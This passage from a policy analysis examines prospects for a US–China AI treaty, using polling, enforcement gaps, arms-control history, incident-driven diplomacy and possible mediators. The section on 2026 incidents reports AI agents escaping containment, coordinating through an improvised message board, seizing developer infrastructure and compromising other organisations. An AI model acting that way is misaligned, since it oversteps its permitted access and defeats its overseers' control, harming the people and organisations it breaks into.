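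Polls that frame the trade-off differently get a more favorable answer. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead. Change Research works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, and both pollsters' results match what their clients might have hoped for. The two results are still consistent, because a voter can accept slower AI development in America and expect China to cheat. Such a voter might support a treaty only if it provided for inspectors.

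Many Americans also misjudge which country is ahead in AI. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of US adults on 22–28 June, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were equal, and a third were unsure. A senator who defended a treaty as a way to preserve the American lead would first have to persuade voters that the lead exists.

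Polls of the Chinese public address the issue less directly. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The results suggest that Xi faces little public pressure to slow AI down, and public opinion could not block a treaty he had decided to sign.

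### Whether officials could keep the promise

A government can sign in good faith and then fail to do what it promised. Asia Society calls the main problem an "expertise-authority gap," meaning that the people with power in both countries have little ability to test models, and those who know how have little authority.

Experts at CAISI, the American testing centre, are vulnerable to political interference. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more authority, but the agency mainly does intelligence work and the office concentrates on defending networks. The Energy Department and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear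 risks in classified conditions since 2024. That experience is useful for a treaty on weapons, but it covers only a small part of the field.

The executive order of 2 June tries to connect some of these elements. Security agencies, working with CAISI, are to design a secret test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. A treaty could build on this procedure, but two features would have to change: developers can refuse to take part, and China could not agree to a common threshold that Washington keeps secret.

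American states are ahead of the federal government on incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. If a treaty required the United States to warn China of an escaped model within 24 hours, a developer could meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline and still make the United States two weeks late. The reports also go to state officials, who have no channel for warning China.

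Congress could fix this with a federal deadline, or make it worse by overriding the state laws without replacing them. Only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

China has stronger legal tools. Since November 2025, operators of Chinese networks have had to report more serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and developers need the Cyberspace Administration's clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. But a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory may not count as a network incident, and an unreleased model may not need clearance. Other bodies also have claims to jurisdiction, including the industry ministry, two security ministries that handle cyber threats, and the army, which follows its own chain of command. Asia Society finds that no Chinese body both specialises in the risks of frontier models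 and has authority across these areas. The diplomats who negotiate a treaty might be unable to make any of these bodies comply.

### Local officials and companies

Local officials in China may weaken even a clear order from Beijing before it reaches a laboratory. Their promotions depend on growth and investment, so they have a reason to protect companies that bring both. In Linfen, a coal and steel city in Shanxi province, officials had air-quality monitors blocked and sprayed with water about a hundred times in 2017 and early 2018 to hide pollution. The central government caught them, and a court sent the former head of the city's environmental bureau to prison. Beijing had already begun sending its own inspectors to the provinces because it could not rely on local reports.

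A province might similarly protect an AI company it regarded as its champion. Local officials could warn the company before an inspection or accept false records. The company could split a forbidden training run into pieces below the reporting threshold, or use smuggled, unregistered chips. Party committees inside companies might stop this, unless the Party itself wanted the run to continue. US officials might be unable to tell local evasion from a secret national project.

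A single US state can put the whole country in breach of its treaty obligations. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate, and that it must review their convictions. President Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court decided that neither the ruling nor Bush's instruction bound the state unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August.

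American companies also have legal ways to resist a treaty. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google is already lobbying against Cotton's bill to track chips, a measure that would make compliance with a treaty easier to verify. If a treaty banned the publication of certain AI research, a company or professor could sue under the First Amendment, and the Constitution would prevail over the treaty.

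All this weakens Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Americans would "more or less" obey any rules while China ignored them. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let the president refuse inspections on national security grounds, an exception the convention does not contain. Still, journalists and judges would probably expose an American breach sooner than a Chinese one.

### Open exit and secret breach

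R Street argues against signing because treaties have failed in two ways. A party can leave openly and start building while the others are still organised around the old limits, or it can stay in the treaty and cheat.

R Street's example of open exit is the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits two years later. R Street argues that planning around the treaty had by then left the other navies at a disadvantage. This is partly true, since the first of the new American battleships did not enter service until 1941. But for much of the treaty's life Congress had paid for fewer ships than the treaty allowed, so American budgets were often the tighter limit. The treaty had also held back the United States, which could build fastest. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70%, and Japan could not keep up. If the same holds for AI, the United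 States, which has thirteen times as many chips as China, would have less to fear from a Chinese exit than China would from an American one.

R Street's example of a secret breach is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a biological weapons industry that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention did not provide for inspections, and complaints had to go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

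R Street says that the Biological Weapons Convention constrained the countries that obeyed it. That is doubtful for the United States, because Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, three years before anyone signed. America would have been just as exposed without the treaty. Still, a promise to stop research gives very little protection when the work fits inside ordinary laboratories that nobody is entitled to inspect. A treaty ban on better AI training methods would have the same weakness.

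Two later treaties failed in both ways. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles, so that neither side could hope to strike first and survive retaliation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade one. Moscow denied the breach for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States kept the treaty in force throughout the dispute but withdrew in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. A day later Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on its land-based missiles.

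Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile with a banned range sixteen days later. Russia had gained a head start of several years on one type of weapon, but the treaty had kept a whole class of missiles out of Europe for more than two decades. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built many such missiles. A US–China treaty on AI could fail for the same reason if a third country caught up.

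START I, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, required each side to cut its long-range nuclear arsenal to 6,000 warheads, as the treaty counted them. Washington and Moscow both met the limit by the 2001 deadline. The treaty stayed in force for its full fifteen years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, the war in Kosovo and the American exit from the ABM Treaty. It helped that inspectors could count the missiles, the limits were equal, and Russia could hardly have afforded more weapons.

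An AI treaty could copy START's counting of large objects, at least for data centres. It would not have START's other advantages, because the two countries start far apart and both can afford to race. Each would also have less time to respond if the other withdrew. The ABM, INF and START treaties each allowed a party to leave with six months' notice, which is short compared with the years it takes to build a missile force. By public measures, the American lead in AI is only about six months. A country could finish its preparations before giving notice and begin a decisive training run on the day its withdrawal took effect.

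### What could deter a breach

No court could order either country back into compliance. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s after an early ruling went against it in a case brought by Nicaragua, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. In 2016 China rejected an arbitration tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea. Each country can also veto enforcement measures in the Security Council.

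The two governments would therefore have to enforce the treaty against each other. The American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?* that catching a violator achieves nothing unless the violator fears the response. Dodge and Hochberg's account of the Treaty of Versailles supports his point, since the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the political will to act.

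The simplest response to a violation is to resume the work the treaty had stopped. A country can credibly threaten this only if it has kept the means to do it. In 1963 the Senate approved a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by 80 votes to 19, partly because Kennedy promised to maintain the weapons laboratories and stay ready to test again. An American president could make senators a similar promise on AI, keeping chips and research teams in reserve by using them for permitted work. This would reassure Washington but alarm Beijing, which would see how quickly the United States could resume the restricted work.

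Suspension is a milder response. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach of a bilateral treaty by one party entitles the other to suspend it in whole or in part. In 2023 Russia stopped participating in New START's inspections and data exchanges, and the United States withheld its own data in return. Both said they would respect the limits on warheads until the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI treaty could allow suspension in steps. If China failed to report an incident, American companies could stop sending reports while the ceiling on training stayed in place.

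Benefits delivered in stages give a country something to lose each month if it breaks the treaty. Rented computing time suits this better than delivered chips, because an American company can cut off a customer in minutes. In November, Washington began to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in third countries. It could offer them monitored access for as long as China complied. Beijing might refuse to let its companies depend on computing that the United States could cut off, although it would have comparable leverage through its supply of rare earths.

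A short term would let both governments revise outdated limits and would give a new American president a way to change the treaty without withdrawing from it. But it can weaken deterrence. Suppose secret training is worth 3 units a month to a country, and the treaty's benefits are worth 2. If its rival takes four months to discover the breach, the country gains 12 units before the benefits stop. Losing the benefits outweighs that gain only if the treaty had more than six months left at discovery, and so more than ten when the cheating began.

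A one-year treaty would pass that test for only its first two months, unless both sides confidently expected to renew it. A two-year treaty that they extended by a year every year would always have at least twelve months left to run. If either side refused to extend it, the other would have a year to prepare, but the threat of lost benefits would be enough to deter cheating only for the first two months of that year.

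## Whether a serious AI incident would bring the two sides to sign

Neither government is close to paying what a treaty with real limits would cost, so many people who want one expect it only after a fright. For an AI incident to lead to a signature, four things would have to be true:

1. Both governments can see that the incident happened and that it was serious.
2. Each blames the technology more than it blames the other.
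3. Diplomats already have a workable text.
4. The leaders act before attention fades.

The Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl accident both led to agreements within a year. Covid-19 did more damage than either, but it drove the United States and China further apart.

### Cuba, 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake the same day. Kennedy and Khrushchev blamed each other for the crisis, but each could see that a war might start without either of them ordering it.

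The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. On 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both ideas predated the crisis. The United States had proposed faster communication between leaders in April 1962, and the Soviet Union had done so in July. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and the British had offered a ban that left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union had turned it down.

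The Cuban missile crisis made American and Soviet leaders more eager to agree on a test ban, but it did not solve the problem of verification. A complete ban would have required visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered at most three visits a year and the United States asked for seven, so the 1963 treaty left out underground tests and banned only the kinds that each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

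A serious AI incident could persuade Trump and Xi to accept a limit on AI training, but they would probably still have no way to verify compliance, because working meters inside chips are years away.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell the public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires a state to immediately report a nuclear accident whose radiation may harm another country. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that day.

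The drafters needed less than four weeks, partly because they could work from voluntary guidelines on reporting. Experts had written these after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the agency published them in 1985. Western governments blamed Soviet secrecy, but Soviet scientists gave an unexpectedly frank account of the Chernobyl accident in Vienna in August 1986, and any government with reactors could imagine having to do the same.

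The convention requires states to report accidents but does not require them to run their reactors safely. States did not adopt a binding agreement on safety until 1994, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is still voluntary.

Diplomats could within weeks adapt the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident to require states to report AI incidents. It would be harder to know when a state had failed to report one. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union disclosed the accident, but an AI system that escapes and is then caught leaves no similar physical trace for other countries to detect.

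### Covid-19

In January 2020 Trump praised China's "efforts and transparency" over the new coronavirus. By March he was calling it the "Chinese virus", and Zhao Lijian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, had suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. The two governments still disagree about where the virus came from.

Everyone could see the harm Covid-19 did, and the World Health Organization's rules, which bound both the United States and China, already required governments to report such outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. Yet the organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a new pandemic agreement, and by then Trump had pulled the United States out of the negotiations.

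The Covid-19 pandemic is evidence against the idea that a bigger disaster makes agreement more likely. Trump first praised China, then blamed it as the outbreak reached America and he most needed someone else to hold responsible. Nobody could prove where the virus came from, so neither government had to give up its own account.

A serious AI attack could easily go the same way. If criminals shut down American hospitals with an altered Chinese open-weight model, investigators might identify the model without learning who had changed it. American politicians would blame China for publishing the weights, and Chinese officials would blame the criminals or suspect an American fabrication.

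### Three alarms in 2026

Three events in 2026 alarmed officials, though none did damage on the scale of Chernobyl.

| Event | What Washington did | What Beijing did | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April | Invited developers to share models before release; restricted foreign access to two of them | Agreed to talks | A dialogue, agreed in May |
| Escaped OpenAI agents, July | Proposed a system for reporting incidents | Accepted it in principle | An incident channel, agreed in September |
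| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | Asked companies to pause some research; told sensitive networks to change their encryption | No public response by 6 December | None so far |

Mythos caused alarm because of what it could do. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reports that three days after the model's release to selected companies, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called finance leaders together to discuss the danger to banks.

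The effect of Mythos on diplomacy is less certain. On 8 May, MacCarthy and Schonander cited it as a reason to open talks on AI risk (*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). The leaders agreed to talks a week later, and MacCarthy and Schonander now call the Mythos announcement the turning point. But Trump had accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing in November 2025, long before the model was publicly known. Bessent gave a different explanation during the summit, saying Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Both explanations may be right, since Mythos made the American lead hard to ignore.

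The escape in July was a real loss of control. Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). The Lowy Institute's *Trump's Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net* says the agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised and took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. In August OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

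The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that Anthropic found its models had compromised three other organisations that month, and that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also gone beyond the limits of their safety tests.

The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident was easy to blame on the technology. An American model had attacked an American company, and a Chinese open model had helped with the defence, as Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Laboratories in both countries had trouble containing their models.

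Bessent said his September talks with He Lifeng covered uncontrolled AI agents. He also described an incident in which Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and said the incident had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). That is an American official's account of what Chinese officials think. Brown adds that Beijing also fears AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information, which Washington would be unlikely to help it prevent.

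The presidents agreed to the incident channel within 66 days of OpenAI's disclosure. The timing and subject of the talks suggest, but do not prove, that the escapes helped bring about the agreement. Progress then slowed. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries planned to set up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

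It is too early to say that the United States and China have missed their chance to sign an agreement. Governments signed the Chernobyl convention 153 days after the explosion. The same interval after OpenAI's disclosure ends on 21 December, a few days after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami. A written agreement at that meeting would match the pace of 1986, but neither government has published a draft.

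The escapes have done less to slow development. When asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He left the decision to the companies, although he said the government reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory continued despite safety concerns.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, that they had told the US government promptly, and that they would not publish their methods.

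*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing the problem with the Trump administration since the summer, and that the administration asked them to pause this line of work. It is unclear whether they all did. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

If his account is right, an administration that publicly opposes slowing AI has been privately slowing parts of it. This weakens the argument that Washington would never restrain its own laboratories. But one of the officials' fears was that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption, so they had a reason to act even without a promise from China.

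There is no public sign that Washington warned Beijing before the announcements. On 6 December, Xinhua reported the companies' statement without comment from the Chinese government, which had had only a day to respond.

If the incident channel was working, an American warning through it could have prevented harm, since Chinese banks may well rely on some of the same cryptographic methods. It could also have deprived American intelligence of a way to read Chinese messages. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, and American spies presumably see the value of doing so too. The NSA did publish advice to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. Chinese engineers can read that advice, so Beijing got an indirect warning without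 details.

### How an incident could make things worse

An incident that frightens a government can also make it want the capability involved. Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to it. The agencies had good defensive reasons, but a Chinese official who read the news would have had the same reasons to want a Chinese equivalent.

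The Cuban missile crisis also pushed the Soviet Union to build more weapons. Soviet leaders concluded that they had backed down partly because they had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had a few dozen of these missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by the end of the decade. The hotline and the test ban made the arms race less dangerous but did not stop it.

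A government could also mistake an accident for an attack. Five days passed between Hugging Face's report of the break-in and OpenAI's public admission. If the agents had broken into a Chinese electricity company instead, Beijing might have spent those days looking at evidence that American software was attacking its power supply. The incident channel would help only if OpenAI had already recognised the agents as its own and told Washington. Even then, Chinese officials would have to believe the break-in was an accident.

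The severity of the incident matters too. According to the Lowy Institute article, many in the industry regard the July escape as a warning shot because it showed that loss of control was a real danger, but the agents were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. So far such warnings have led the two governments to talk but not to limit anything. A much worse incident would increase the pressure for limits, but also the pressure to blame someone, and it might do harm that no later treaty could undo.

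### What forecasters can say

Analysts who follow the talks mostly make their forecasts in words rather than numbers. Those who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon but modest steps were possible. Kimmel's small poll collected numerical forecasts, but of whether talks would be productive, not whether anyone would sign. Such judgements can also be too pessimistic, as MacCarthy and Schonander's judgement about a crisis mechanism was.

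A probability would mean little without an exact question. If the question were "Will the United States and China sign an AI agreement by the end of 2027?", a two-page memorandum on whom to call could count as a yes. A useful question would specify that the agreement must bind both states under international law, and would name at least one thing the agreement must forbid or require.

In almost 48 years of diplomatic relations, the United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting either side's weapons. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a rough starting estimate of (0 + 1)/(48 + 2), or 2% a year, for such a treaty. The two countries signed or extended agreements on hotlines or military safety at sea and in the air in at least four of those years (1998, 2008, 2014 and 2015), so the same rule gives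 at least 10% a year for an agreement of that kind. The chance of a short text on the incident channel should be well above 10%, because the presidents have already said they want the channel. There is no similar reason to raise the 2% estimate for a limit on training.

These figures cover all years, most of which had no major scare. To estimate the chance of a signature after a scare, a forecaster could assess the four conditions separately. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that those before it held, an incident would lead to a signature about 24% of the time. Diplomats cannot do much about how visible the incident is or whom the public blames, but they can prepare a text. If that raised the chance of having one ready from 70% to 95%, the chance of a signature would rise to about 33%.

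## What a mediating country could do

A third country could help Washington and Beijing prepare a treaty text before the next serious incident. *International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) defines mediation as an outsider's attempt to reduce or settle a conflict through negotiation, with the consent of both sides. A mediator does not use force or try to make one side win, and unlike an arbitrator, it cannot impose a decision.

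### Three jobs for a mediator

Zartman and Touval drew on eight cases and found that mediators carry messages, draft terms and change what the parties stand to gain or lose.

| Job | What the mediator needs | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying messages | Access to both leaders, discretion and accuracy | Telling Beijing privately that Washington would admit inspectors if Beijing did |
| Drafting terms | Technical knowledge and a sense of what each side really wants | Writing the list of incidents that each government must report |
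| Changing incentives | Something both sides value, such as money, markets or political support | Paying for inspections, or withholding support from whichever side refuses them |

Governments that can easily contact each other may still need a third country to carry their offers, because a direct offer can look like weakness and a public one like propaganda. On 28 July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in a letter that he would stop testing nuclear weapons, and he announced it on television the next day. American officials saw this as a publicity stunt, partly because of the timing. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) advises governments to discuss such steps privately before announcing them.

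A mediator does not have to be neutral. Governments accept a mediator if they think it can get them a better result than they could get alone, and a mediator close to one side may be able to persuade that side to agree. After India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, Pakistan let the Soviet Union mediate even though the Soviets had supported India. The Soviet Union wanted to keep Pakistan from moving closer to China, and it had enough influence over India to secure its agreement. Similarly, China might accept British help if it believed that Britain could obtain an American concession.

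Mediators often have less power than people expect. Their influence comes mainly from the parties' need for a settlement, which a mediator can point out but cannot create. In the cases Zartman and Touval studied, the mediators' reputations depended on reaching an agreement, while the parties were unwilling to give up their conflict. A country that offered to mediate on AI would probably be in the same position, since the lack of a treaty is not obviously harming either Washington or Beijing.

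### Messages through Pakistan and India

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, the United States and the People's Republic of China had no diplomatic relations. Their ambassadors met occasionally in Warsaw, but too many officials knew about those talks for them to stay secret. Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, who was on good terms with both countries, to tell Beijing that he wanted high-level contact. Yahya delivered the message in November 1970, and Pakistani diplomats brought back the replies. In July 1971 Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger pretended to be ill during a visit to Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing. Days later Nixon announced that he would visit China.

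Both countries feared the Soviet Union and wanted to talk, so Yahya did not need to draft terms or offer inducements, and he did neither. But his army had been killing Bengali civilians in East Pakistan since March 1971, and Nixon and Kissinger muted their criticism partly to protect the channel.

India had done the same job twenty years earlier with a much worse result. On 3 October 1950 Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. India promptly passed on the warning, but American officials discounted it because they thought Panikkar too sympathetic to Beijing. The troops crossed, and China entered the war that month. Today, an Indian diplomat's message to Washington that a Chinese AI agent had escaped by accident would help only if Americans trusted the diplomat.

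### Algeria and the American hostages

Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States froze Iran's assets. In the last months of the crisis Iranian negotiators would not meet the Americans, so Algerian diplomats travelled between them. According to Zartman and Touval, the United States accepted Algeria as mediator because Algeria could reach people close to Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. Algeria seems to have hoped for American goodwill in its dispute with Morocco over Western Sahara.

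Under the agreement of 19 January 1981, Algeria did more than carry messages. It issued the main texts in its own name, and the United States and Iran separately agreed to them. The United States moved about $8 billion of Iranian money into an account at the Bank of England controlled by Algeria's central bank. The central bank could release the money once Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran. A tribunal in The Hague, with three American members, three Iranian members and three from other countries, took over the remaining claims and was still at work more than forty years later.

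By then both governments wanted a settlement. Iran was at war with Iraq and had gained what political advantage it could from the hostages, and Jimmy Carter was about to leave office. Algeria gave the two governments, which distrusted each other, a way to carry out both sides of an exchange at the same moment.

A deal that traded chips for limits on AI would need a similar trustee. A third country could hold the chips in its own data centres and give Chinese companies access for as long as inspectors reported compliance. It would have to certify every month that China had not carried out a forbidden training run, whereas Algeria had to certify only one visible event, the departure of 52 American hostages from Iran.

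### Sweden's seismologists

By 1976 governments had been arguing for almost two decades about whether they could detect secret underground nuclear tests. Sweden had no nuclear weapons, but it had expertise in seismology, the study of tremors from earthquakes and explosions. On 26 March it submitted two working papers on a test ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story*. The conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July.

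The group's task was to design a monitoring system without waiting for a treaty. Dahlman, who chaired much of the work, describes it in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013). Experts met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in their home countries built and tested equipment. By 1978 they had a basic design with more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging data and international centres to process it.

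The group ran its first large trial in late 1984, after the Soviet Union had broken off its main nuclear arms talks with the United States and before new ones opened in March 1985. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries reported data, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed it. In March 1986, while the two governments were arguing about Gorbachev's halt to testing, the experts held their twenty-first session in Geneva (Conference on Disarmament, 1986). The group kept working until negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, and the group's design became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. The treaty is still not in force, but most of the seismic network is running.

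Dahlman attributes the success partly to the group's official standing. It belonged to an intergovernmental conference, so governments were willing to send experts and pay for stations, but taking part did not commit them to negotiating a treaty. The group also had only two chairmen in twenty years.

A similar group on AI could test power meters, chip registers and ways of checking a training run while Washington and Beijing argued about what to limit. Its task would be harder, because the seismologists could practise on earthquakes, which no government keeps secret, whereas AI experts would need access to data centres. The seismologists also had twenty years, and a method of monitoring AI might be out of date in three.

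### The six nations' offer

In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called on the nuclear powers to stop testing and building nuclear weapons. In October 1985 they asked Reagan and Gorbachev to halt tests for twelve months and offered to arrange third-party verification, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1985). By then Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests, but Reagan had refused to do the same.

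On 7 August 1986, at Ixtapa in Mexico, the six leaders made the offer specific. The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 14 de agosto de 1986 dirigida al Secretario General* (1986) contains the text. They proposed:

- five to eight linked seismic stations around each of the three main test sites, at Nevada, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya, for an initial year
- observers from the six countries at 20 to 30 existing stations in each superpower, to check that operators used the instruments properly and reported all the data
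- inspections of suspicious tremors and of large chemical explosions, which might look like nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union would receive all the data from the test-site stations, and the six governments would pay for the scheme. Rajiv Gandhi of India said the six governments' "geographical reach, technological competence and independence of bloc rivalries should command acceptance".

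*‘At last, our voice is heard in the world’* (Karamouzi, 2019) reports that the Soviet Union appreciated the six countries' offers to verify a halt to nuclear testing but preferred a simple halt. The Americans and the French had dismissed the initiative from the start, and France doubted that the six had the means to check. Western governments also thought it hypocritical that three of the six, including India, had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

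Washington had concerns besides verification. Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, and it carried out more than 20 tests during the nineteen months in which the Soviet Union carried out none. An offer of seismic stations could not have removed the need Reagan saw for testing. An offer to inspect data centres would fail in the same way if either government's real objection was that it wanted to train larger models.

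The superpowers did monitor tests on each other's soil, but with their own experts. American and Soviet specialists discussed testing in Geneva from 25 July to 1 August 1986, days before the Ixtapa meeting, according to a Reagan Library document (1986). In 1988 they visited each other's test sites and measured explosions together, and in 1990 their governments ratified two older treaties that limited the size of tests. Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's halt to testing helped to revive the subject. NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call* reported that in January 1988 the six suggested the UN do the monitoring instead.

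Karamouzi finds it "quite a stretch" to credit the six leaders with the arms-control breakthrough of those years, although they did draw public attention to nuclear testing. Sweden took part in both efforts, and its little-noticed technical work had much more lasting results than the leaders' declarations.

### Whom both capitals might accept

No government appears to have publicly offered to mediate between the United States and China on AI in 2025 or 2026. Several have hosted meetings that both countries attended, which is easier and less risky than mediating. The table roughly assesses seven candidates.

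| Candidate | Access to both capitals | Technical skill | Acceptability | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Good, with strains in both | Many engineers, little frontier development | Doubtful in Beijing | Influence over the rules, and access to the technology |
| Singapore | Very good | Strong for its size | Good in both | Stable trade with both |
| Switzerland | Good | Strong universities | Good in both | Geneva's standing as a place for talks |
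| United Kingdom | Excellent in Washington, fair in Beijing | The strongest public testing body on the list | Poor in Beijing for inspections | Safety, and influence beyond its size |
| European Union | Regular but quarrelsome | Strong in regulation and research | Doubtful in both | Less dependence on either |
| Qatar or the United Arab Emirates | Good | Growing, little experience of verification | Fair in both | Prestige, and American chips |
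| UN Secretary-General | Guaranteed by the office | Depends on outside experts | Good in Beijing, poor in Washington | A role for the UN |

India's biggest handicap as a mediator is its border dispute with China. In June 2020 a fight in the Galwan Valley killed twenty Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. The two countries agreed on patrols in October 2024 and have since repaired some of their ties, but the border is still unsettled. India also belongs to the Quad, a group with the United States, Japan and Australia that Beijing regards as an attempt to contain it. India cannot count on good relations with the United States either. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half as a penalty for buying Russian oil, before a deal in early 2026 lowered them.

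India also dislikes outside mediation in its own disputes. When Trump offered in February 2025 to help with the border dispute, Delhi declined. India might be better suited to a narrower job, such as supplying some of the inspectors for an AI agreement without leading the negotiations. In 1953, only three years after Washington had ignored Panikkar's warning, the United States and China both accepted Indian troops as guards for more than 22,000 prisoners of the Korean War who had refused to go home. India did not have to bring the two sides together on anything else.

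The European Union has disputes with both countries. It has put extra duties on Chinese electric cars and objects to China's support for Russia's war economy. It argues with Washington about tariffs and EU laws on American technology companies. But it has experience as a go-between. In 2021 and 2022, EU diplomats in Vienna carried proposals between American and Iranian delegations that would not meet, and then wrote a final text, though the two governments never agreed on it. EU member states can also disagree with one another. France at first opposed EU membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

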